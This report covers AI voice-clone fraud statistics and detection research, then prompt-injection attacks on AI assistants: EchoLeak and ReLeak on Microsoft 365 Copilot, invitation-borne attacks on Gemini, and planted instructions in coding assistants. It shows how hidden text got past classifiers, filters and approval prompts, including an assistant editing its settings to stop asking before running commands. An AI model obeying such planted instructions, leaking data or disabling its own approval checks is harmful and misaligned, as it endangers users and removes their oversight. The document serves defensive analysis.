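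Calling back can fail if the impostor has taken over the real person's Signal account, because the reply would reach the impostor, who could then confirm the false message. The FBI therefore recommends checking a new number or account through a contact method the victim has already confirmed. It also tells people never to share an authentication code with anyone, even someone they think they know. Someone who follows that rule can keep control of their account even if the voice fools them.

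## How much voice fraud was reported, and who can recognise a cloned voice

A few famous cases, such as the attempts to impersonate Crosetto and Rubio, can't show how common voice fraud is. In April 2026 the FBI published its first count of complaints involving AI, which covers 2025. It combines voice cloning with other uses of AI, such as chatbots and fake videos, so the amount lost to cloned voices remains unknown.

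### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, mostly to investment schemes. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to this type of fraud |
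|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment) | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The FBI's figures by type of crime, including the smaller categories, add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves out about 40% of the AI-related complaints and 11% of the losses.

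The $632 million for investment schemes covers more than voice fraud. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to write thousands of different conversations with potential victims, as well as some who fake the voices and faces of celebrities. Calls from a supposed relative in distress depend much more on the voice. Victims reported losing over $5 million to them, but it's unclear from the FBI's wording whether all of those calls involved AI.

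A single fraud against a business can cost far more. The €95 million that Fideuram sent to fraudsters is more than three times the FBI's total for AI-related losses from business email compromise, so one large case could greatly change the total for a whole category.

The FBI marks a complaint as "AI Related" if the information in it refers to AI. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign details such as the type of crime, but the label doesn't require evidence that the criminals used AI. For example, a victim of a fake fund that promised AI-powered trading might mention AI even if the fraudsters never used it.

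The FBI's figures probably miss more AI-related fraud than they wrongly include. A victim who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was synthetic, and the FBI says many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. Many people also never report fraud, which is why AARP, an American organisation for older people, considers the FBI's totals only a fraction of the true losses. Losses to AI-related fraud are therefore likely to be higher than $893 million, though the FBI's figures give no way to estimate how much higher.

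People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of losses to all online crime, so the FBI's figures give little support to the idea that AI fraud mainly hurts the elderly. The figures also can't show a trend yet, because the FBI didn't use the AI label before 2025. If they rise next year, part of the increase may be because victims have become quicker to suspect AI.

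Companies that sell fraud protection also measure it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the identity-checking company Sum and Substance that the number of deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media) detected in fraud quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. But a company also detects more deepfakes when it gains customers or improves its software. McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* draws on an April 2023 survey of more than 7,000 adults. A survey can count victims who never complained to the authorities, but only if they noticed that the voice was fake.

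### Listening tests

Most listeners do only a little better than guessing at telling a cloned voice from a real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. They asked 300 listeners to label single clips, usually about five seconds long, as real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

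Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. They ran three experiments with 50 people each, using 40 human voices, clones of those voices, and 40 generic AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. Listeners recognised many of the generic voices as artificial but labelled the clones human almost as often as the real voices. But the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every clip, which may have taken away useful clues.

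Breathing does seem to be one of those clues. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same real and cloned voices to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. The listeners were right 54% of the time. Those who said they had paid attention to breathing did slightly better, while attention to inflection made no clear difference. Listeners' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

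The largest experiment was an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested speech from 138 systems and told players after each clip whether they had been right. Players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, and soon stopped improving. They had the most trouble with fakes from commercial systems, which they recognised 61.3% of the time, very close to Barrington and colleagues' result for ElevenLabs.

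| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices | Real voices judged correctly | Synthetic voices judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Clones | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | 50 | Generic | 81% | 59% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 50 | Clones | 62% | 42% |
| Lavan and colleagues, third test | 50 | Clones and generic | 72% | 30% of clones, 61% of generic |
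| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | Clones | 56% | 51% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Many kinds | 64% | 71% |

In a similar game in 2021, players correctly identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real recordings. Accuracy on fakes has hardly changed since, but on real speech it has fallen by almost nine percentage points. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings.

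Two other explanations are possible. Some of the real recordings came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, and they may have been harder to judge. The fakes in the newer game were also different, which can affect how people hear real voices. Lavan and colleagues' listeners labelled 81% of the human voices as human when the AI voices were generic, but other listeners labelled only 62% of the same recordings as human when the AI voices were clones. Players in the 2026 game may have doubted real speech because the game contained convincing fakes, without having become more suspicious in daily life.

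One much smaller experiment produced a worse result. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 listeners 16 short clips of scam calls, half read by people and half by generic AI voices, using the same four scripts. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be guesswork. This suggests that they heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because the human readers sounded stilted reading a script with every "uh" and "um" written in. The experiment used only two human readers and two AI voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

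None of these experiments shows whether the man who called Moratti pretending to be Crosetto used software or was a good mimic, but people may find software harder to detect. In Groh and colleagues' study of political speeches, described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners found it harder to recognise a fake when a computer produced the voice than when an actor did.

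### When nobody expects a fake

The people in these tests knew that some of the voices were artificial. Ivory and colleagues think detection rates may be substantially lower in ordinary life, where people usually assume a message is genuine until something makes them suspicious.

In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues asked 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, whether two clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people whom the researchers had paired for their similar voices, the typical listener said yes in about 11% of cases.

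These listeners had never met the speakers. A parent knows a child's voice far better and might notice a wrong phrase or rhythm, but might also be too frightened to listen closely. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes simulated scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends. The calls used a cloned voice and seemed to come from a number the recipient trusted, as a real fraudster's might. They were highly persuasive, but fourteen participants are too few to give a success rate.

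Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, presented scam calls to 4,100 American adults, as recordings or transcripts, and asked what they would do. Of the responses, 16.5% indicated compliance. When the caller posed as a relative in distress, up to 36% of participants said they would or might do what the caller asked. The best AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones.

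These people were answering a hypothetical question, so some would probably have hung up on a real caller. Others might have been more vulnerable if they had thought their own child was in danger. The experiment shows that many people find such requests plausible, but it did not measure how many would pay.

The low cost of AI callers may matter more than their persuasiveness. Heiding and colleagues calculated that scam calls lose money if the caller earns American wages, but that several AI models could make them profitable. The comparison with American wages overstates the change for gangs whose labour already costs much less. The FBI's report describes investment scams run from Southeast Asia with the forced labour of trafficking victims.

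Telling people where a recording came from may not help them much in detecting synthetic speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. The researchers varied the instructions, the listeners' mood and the labels describing each recording's origin, but none of these had a clear overall effect on accuracy. Listeners detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict. They still rated its quality differently from that of real speech, so they seem to have heard a difference without realising that it indicated synthetic speech.

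### Automatic detectors outside the laboratory

A detector is a program that scores how likely a recording is to be fake. Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5% of the clips in their game, far more than the human players did. But they had trained it partly on public data, and most of the clips also came from public collections. Detectors usually do much worse on recordings unlike their training data.

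Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2022, when *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* compared detectors on a standard benchmark and on recordings collected from the internet. Error rates were often several times as high on the internet recordings, where many detectors did no better than guessing. Training the best detector on more of the benchmark's data didn't help.

Chandra and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer material: 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free deepfake-checking service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They tested three freely available detectors and measured each by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random real recording. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

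| Detector | AUC on the original benchmark | AUC on recordings from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

All three had been almost perfect on the older benchmark but were nearly useless on the new recordings. Training them on 60% of the new material raised their accuracy on the rest to between 82% and 86%. Much of the original failure therefore came from outdated training data. Developers can replace that data, but they will have to keep doing so as new voice generators appear.

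The best commercial detector reached 89% accuracy and caught 84% of the fakes. These figures may be slightly too high, because the correct answers depended partly on products like those in the test. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. But users had often submitted recordings because they couldn't decide for themselves whether they were fake, so the collection was probably harder than average.

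Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, because their own analysts disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they checked twice. But two analysts can agree and both be wrong. These analysts could also look up the source of a recording, which someone on a phone call can't easily do.

Even a detector with 89% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms on a phone network, where nearly all calls are genuine. The best commercial detector's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of real recordings. Suppose a phone company used it on a million calls, 1,000 of them with cloned voices. It would catch about 840 of the clones but also raise about 70,000 false alarms. Customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings, because there would be more than 80 false alarms for each clone caught.

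### Compression, noise and new generators

Chandra and colleagues' recordings came mostly from social media, not phone calls. Phone calls add another difficulty because the network compresses speech, which can remove the faint traces a detector relies on.

In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested how phone-style compression affects two simple detectors of fake speech. They measured the equal error rate, the share of mistakes when a detector's threshold is set so that it misjudges real and fake speech equally often. Compressing the test recordings raised the rate from 9.5% to 23.5% for a detector that used 36 features of the sound. The rate rose from 17.0% to 22.9% for a detector that used only four features, all related to the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. The first detector was much better on clean recordings, but compression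 eliminated its advantage. Commercial detectors are more complex and may lose more or less accuracy than these did.

Newer compression methods create a different problem because they use a neural network to rebuild the speech at the receiving end. Some voice generators finish with the same step, so a genuine recording can pick up traces of a synthetic one. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that this compression badly affects existing detectors. The effect is worst for detectors trained on real speech that had gone through such a network as a stand-in for fakes, because they misclassify more genuine speech as fake.

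Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that detectors made more errors as audio was compressed more heavily, but the kind of error depended on the compression method. Two methods mainly made real speech look fake, while a third made detectors more likely to miss fakes. A phone company couldn't fix both problems by changing how readily its detector flags speech as fake. Kim and colleagues instead adjusted the compression method to preserve more of the information detectors use, which improved several detectors' results.

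Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained their detectors on recent material, accuracy was about 8% lower on clips with background noise and 18% lower on clips with music. The detectors missed many more fakes when music was playing, so a fraudster could hide a clone by adding music. Accuracy was also about 7% lower for languages other than English, which matters for cases like Crosetto's.

Detectors may miss speech from new generators they were not trained on. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the main public benchmarks, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contain no speech from three recent generators, Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS. It also notes that most detectors are designed to analyse a complete recording. Someone on a live call needs a warning before agreeing to send money, so a detector would have to work from only part of the conversation.

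### Asking for consent before cloning a voice

Companies that sell voice cloning could try to stop impostors earlier by checking that the person whose voice they copy has agreed. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined products from six companies. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, states that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

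Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). They only asked users to confirm, by ticking a box or similar, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript required a recording of someone reading a consent statement, but Consumer Reports found this easy to get around. Resemble AI's safeguards were also stronger than a tick-box, though not foolproof. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, five of the six companies had safeguards that were easy to bypass.

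A tick-box may discourage people who want to stay within the rules, and it gives a company grounds to close an account afterwards, but it can't stop a fraudster who is prepared to lie. A spoken statement is harder to fake because old speeches and voicemails are unlikely to contain the right words, though an impostor could try to generate the statement with a voice clone from a less careful company.

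Consumer Reports wants companies to use technical means to confirm that speakers have consented to cloning, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Around the time Consumer Reports published its report, ElevenLabs announced a partnership with Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. Better detection might help people who receive a message in a cloned voice, but it doesn't establish whether the speaker agreed to the cloning.

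According to Barrington and colleagues, American authorities fined Steven Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million for calls in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell Democrats not to vote in a primary election. The telecommunications company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. The man who made the recording with ElevenLabs' software had charged $150.

Fraudsters could still use other tools if these six companies made their checks stricter. Many voice generators are open source, so people can run them on their own computers without a company's permission. A fraudster who switched to one of these would lose little realism. In Müller and Choong's game, players recognised 65.9% of the fakes from the family of models that dominates open-source speech generation, compared with 61.3% of those from commercial products.

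## EchoLeak and the Gemini invitations: instructions hidden in office data

In 2025 two teams of researchers showed that an outsider could manipulate someone's AI assistant by sending that person an email or a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. Unlike a fraudster with a cloned voice, the attacker does not have to convince a person. One team got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak private data. The other got Google's Gemini to leak data, delete appointments and open the windows of a flat. Both were live demonstrations, and no real-world attack using either method has come to light.

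### From a stranger's email to a web address

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their company's material. It searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email the company's employees, and Copilot searches those emails too.

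Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, discovered that this was enough to steal data and called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) describes how the attack worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot about a project's budget. Copilot retrieves the budget, some internal messages and a seemingly relevant email from a stranger. The email contains instructions to find the most sensitive information in the model's prompt and put it in a web address. The model then writes an answer containing an image at that address. To display the image, the employee's browser requests the address, and the request reaches the stranger's server, which records the whole address, including the secret. The employee sees at most what looks like a broken image.

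Microsoft had prepared for much of this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, traces how the attack got past one defence after another.

| Defence | Its purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Stop emails that contain instructions for the model | It didn't recognise the email as an attack |
| Link and image filter | Remove outside addresses from Copilot's answers | It missed the address |
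| Content Security Policy, a list of sites from which the page may load images | Block requests to unknown servers | It allowed a request to a Microsoft service, which passed the request on |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | Copilot left out the email |

The theft was possible because none of these defences kept the stranger's email and the company's files out of the same prompt. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside it. Willison didn't think this needed a new name, because a dozen products had already had similar flaws. Ravia makes a narrower claim to novelty, that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or let the attacker take only certain kinds of data.

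Aim Labs needed several attempts to make the attack zero-click. One version required the employee to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar website. The final version required neither, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that this worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

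The attack could reach anything in the model's prompt at the time: the conversation so far, the retrieved documents and details such as the user's name. That could include very sensitive material, but not everything the employee had permission to open.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs by April and completed them in May, working on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June.

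Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Aim Labs knew of none. Victims would have had trouble noticing the theft because Copilot didn't mention the email, so the best evidence is probably in Microsoft's records. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was real-world only in that it targeted a real product, since no victims are known. They worked entirely from public information and didn't repeat the attack.

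### Invitations that could open a window

In August 2025 a second team published a broader set of attacks on Google's assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The researchers sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the titles and followed the instructions. The attacks also worked by email. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, though some people's calendar settings would have blocked invitations from strangers.

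Gemini has a central model that plans each task and separate agents for services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Home. Google had barred the agents from starting one another, but the calendar agent's output, including invitation titles, went to the central model, which could start any agent. Instructions hidden in an invitation could therefore lead Gemini to turn on a boiler or, on an Android phone, join a Zoom call and show the user on video. In several demonstrations, Gemini acted only after the user's next reply, so the user might not have connected the action with the invitation.

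Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of 14 scenarios, first without new defences and then with five that they proposed.

| Scenarios | Original risk | Estimated risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the user on video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm (an attack that sends itself to the victim's contacts) | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
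| Abusing the user verbally, turning on a boiler, switching lights, finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

They adapted their method from a security standard for cars. It combines the worst harm an attack could do with a "likelihood", the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks scored 3 for opportunity, preparation time and needing only ordinary equipment, and 2 for skill, knowledge of the target and what the user had to do. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

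The score measures how easy an attack is, not how likely someone is to try it. It doesn't account for how few homes have motorised windows connected to Gemini. A burglar would need a victim who had such windows and who also asked Gemini about their calendar at the right time.

The study's most prominent figure is that 73% of the threats carried a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, in that range. The researchers may have counted the Zoom scenario twice, since they carried it out by both invitation and email. That would give 11 out of 15, or 73%.

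The difference is trivial, but some of the ratings also go beyond what the team demonstrated. The worm is rated critical, but the researchers only argue that it would be possible because they were able to steal email subject lines. For phishing, they cite a demonstration in which Gemini recommended a real fundraising page, and reason that an attacker could substitute a fake one. For disinformation, they rely on another researcher's earlier work.

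The team reported its findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Before the study appeared, Google had extended its use of confirmation requests for sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to detect planted instructions. Google says these defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations, but it gives no figures. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its working products.

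The lower ratings in the table apply to the researchers' own list of defences, which only partly matches Google's, and rest on an assumption about future attackers, so they don't measure how safe Gemini became. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. That gives scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One extra point on any score would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return all six medium risks to high. A single attacker who found an easy way round the defences would justify that point.

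### Three conditions for data theft

EchoLeak and the Gemini thefts depended on the same three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The assistant had access to private data, it read text from outsiders, and it had a way to send data out. Copilot had access to the employee's files, read a stranger's email, and could send data out through an image that the browser would fetch. Gemini had access to the user's meetings and emails, read the planted text, and could send data out by opening a web browser.

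Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but the first two are part of the product, because people want an office assistant that can read their mail and knows their files. Microsoft had tried to remove the third with a filter and a list of approved sites, but almost anything that makes a computer contact a server, including a picture, can carry data out.

The three conditions apply only to data theft. Opening a window sends out no data, so even a perfect block on outgoing data would not have protected the researchers' flat. The attack requires text from an outsider and a tool that can act. Coding assistants can be attacked in the same way, because they may read an outsider's text in a code repository and can run commands.

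### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the risk can be reduced but not eliminated. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually correct a confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He concludes that a system shouldn't use one if its owners can't tolerate the remaining risk.

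Google takes a similar view of its own products. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and describes a continuous cycle of finding new attacks and retraining the defences.

Other researchers propose limiting the harm a fooled model can do by having ordinary software, rather than the model, decide what the assistant may do after it reads an outsider's text. David C also supports this work, and cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on it. The two sides therefore disagree less about engineering than about what would count as a fix. Such a design could guarantee that an assistant never sends a file to a stranger, even if the model remains easy to fool.

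David C recommends an especially simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak at once, because an assistant that had just read a stranger's email couldn't read anything the stranger had no right to see, such as the company's budget.

Many useful requests would also break the rule. An employee might ask the assistant to check a supplier's invoice against the contract, which requires both the supplier's text and the company's private file. A strict version of the rule would forbid that, and a looser one would need someone to decide which suppliers to trust. Every other defence also has drawbacks.

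| Defence | What it does | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting or labelling outsiders' instructions | Makes the model less likely to follow them | Small, though honest emails that contain instructions may cause false alarms |
| Using only internal sources unless the user asks for others | Keeps strangers' emails out of most answers | Answers may omit relevant messages from customers or suppliers |
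| Reducing privileges after the model reads outside text | Keeps that text away from private files and powerful tools | The assistant can't do tasks that need both |
| Asking the user to approve sensitive actions | Gives the user a chance to stop an attack | Frequent interruptions, which users may learn to click through |
| Running the task with and without the outside text, and asking the user if the results differ | Reveals actions that the outside text caused | Extra computing, and a question whenever an honest email changes the result |
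| Blocking outside addresses in answers | Closes one route for stolen data | No outside links or pictures |

These drawbacks follow from how the defences work, but the studies of EchoLeak and Gemini didn't measure them. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping external messages away from Copilot could make it miss relevant information, but they didn't test their proposals. Gavish says that training Gemini to ignore planted instructions has not made it less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures. Without measurements, a company can't tell how much of an assistant's usefulness it gives up by adopting these defences.

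The cheapest defences in the table are also the least certain to work. A classifier has to distinguish attacks from ordinary emails, which are also full of instructions. Ravia notes that the EchoLeak email could easily pass for a message to its human recipient, which makes detection "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)". David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can always reword their instructions, and of products whose sellers claim they stop prompt injection. Aim Labs sells a guardrail against attacks like EchoLeak, so it has an interest in the view that they can be detected.

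Asking for approval is more reliable in principle, since the software can refuse to act until the user agrees, but it also makes the user responsible for spotting the attack. Nassi and colleagues left another of their ideas, a countdown with a cancel button, out of their risk estimate because it relies on the user. Much the same objection applies to a confirmation request that appears ten times a day.

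Reddy and Gujral also assess which defences would have stopped each part of EchoLeak. They expect that strict control of the addresses a browser may contact would have been enough to stop the zero-click leak, but that separating outside text from inside text would not have been enough by itself. This is a reasoned judgement, because they say they ran no experiments, although they refer at one point to "our tests" of these defences.

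Even a very strict design can't rule out a misleading summary of a stranger's email, because the model has to read the email to summarize it, and the email's text may distort the result. Gemini's recommendation of a fundraising page needed no private data, and the only result was a misleading answer. Software that can stop an assistant from sending a file can't easily check whether its answer is misleading.

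SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built vulnerable databases into much of the web, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and David C fears a similar wave of attacks may follow if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

### Later flaws in Copilot

Researchers have since broken Microsoft's Copilot assistant several more times. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) described one such attack by the security company Varonis. One click on a link exposed the user's name, location and details from past chats, and the attack continued after the user closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

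Varonis then found that a similar method worked on the business version of Copilot, which has access to far more data. Its *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, explains that a link to Microsoft's own website could carry instructions, which Copilot followed as if the user had typed them. Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put what it found, such as the title of an email containing a login code, into the address of an image. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says that security tools were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

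The last step closely resembled EchoLeak. Microsoft's safeguard for making images in Copilot's answers harmless acted too late. The browser's list of approved sites should then have blocked the request, but it allowed a request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, and Microsoft left it there, whatever it did about the service that EchoLeak had used for the same purpose.

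SearchLeak also exposes a weakness in some of the proposed designs. Labelling outsiders' text, or reducing the assistant's privileges after it reads such text, works only if the software can identify which text came from an outsider. In SearchLeak, the attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. A defence would have had to treat the contents of a link as untrusted even when the user deliberately clicked it.

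In August 2026 the security company Rubrik demonstrated an attack called ChatMate. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that opened a two-way channel into the victim's Copilot session once the victim asked a question about it. The attacker could then read each response and decide what to ask next, whereas an EchoLeak attacker would have had to write all the instructions in advance.

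The closest repeat of EchoLeak came in December 2026 from the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, which had found three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and named them ReLeak. As in EchoLeak, the victim received an email, never opened it, and later asked Copilot an ordinary question. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another and code in the third. Copilot's sandbox, an enclosed area for running code, was supposed to block outgoing traffic but didn't.

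Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The hackers in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) were Cato's researchers, although the headline refers to a "campaign" against victims. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

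That verdict understates what the individual repairs achieved. None of these reports describes the original EchoLeak route working again, and the later attacks usually had to combine several flaws, so the layers of defence do make attacks harder. More flaws may also have been found because more researchers are looking. Varonis, Rubrik and Cato all sell security products and benefit from publicity about such flaws.

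It is a fair judgement of the general problem. More than a year after Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, an unread email from a stranger could still make Copilot leak private data, and Cato found three routes before Microsoft closed them. This supports David C's view that repairs reduce the risk without removing it. These attacks are much weaker evidence about the stricter designs, because Copilot hadn't fully adopted them. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft had added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts, but ReLeak could work only because Copilot still read strangers' emails alongside private files.

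## Coding assistants: Amazon Q, the Nx packages and Cline

A coding assistant can do more damage than an office assistant if it follows a stranger's instructions, because it can usually run commands on the developer's computer. Between July 2025 and February 2026, attackers put unauthorised code into three pieces of software that developers download, and each incident involved an AI coding tool. Amazon's assistant Q shipped with an instruction to wipe users' machines. Malicious copies of the Nx build tool used victims' own AI tools to look for secrets. An attacker probably gained the means to publish a release of the coding assistant Cline through an AI agent that sorted its bug reports. The code reached users in all three cases, although the people behind the Amazon Q and Cline incidents may have wanted to make a point rather than do harm.

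### Strangers' text and a developer's permissions

A developer might ask an assistant such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot (a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot) to add a feature to a program. The assistant reads the project's files, plans the work, edits code, installs packages and runs tests. It works with the developer's permissions, which may include access to passwords and cloud accounts and the right to publish software.

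Strangers write much of the text that coding assistants read. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers copy code from public repositories, connect their assistants to web pages and chat services, and download rule files and "skills" that tell an assistant how to work. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account can publish a skill. The paper cites a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills, though not all of these were malicious.

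Researchers found flaws in Copilot and Cursor that turned such text into commands. In Copilot, instructions hidden in a project's files could lead the assistant to edit a settings file so that it no longer asked before running commands. It would then run the attacker's commands without any action by the developer. This flaw is usually numbered CVE-2025-53773, though Liu and colleagues list it as CVE-2025-62222. In Cursor (CVE-2025-54135), the hidden instructions could arrive in a Slack message. If a developer asked Cursor to summarise the channel, whoever had posted the message could take control of the assistant.

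Liu and colleagues describe no victims of either flaw. The Copilot case still shows a basic design mistake, because an approval requirement gives little protection if the assistant can switch it off.

### The AIShellJack experiments

The same researchers had earlier measured how often planted text makes coding assistants run commands (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Your AI, My Shell*). Their program, AIShellJack, put 314 malicious instructions, one at a time, into rule files for real software projects. The instructions covered 70 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as searching for passwords or creating a user account. The researchers adapted them from a public library of tests for security software, removed words such as "steal", and presented each one as a compulsory first step. AIShellJack then prompted the assistant to reorganise the project's code according to the rules,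 and recorded the commands it ran within three minutes.

The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code 1.102, and let both run commands without asking for approval. When Cursor selected the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. They also compared editors and models on one of these projects.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
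|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini followed the planted instructions far more often in Cursor than in Copilot, and Claude showed a smaller gap in the same direction. With 314 instructions per test, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The software around a model therefore strongly affects how well it resists planted instructions. The researchers recorded only commands and changed files, so they couldn't tell which part of the editors' design caused the gaps.

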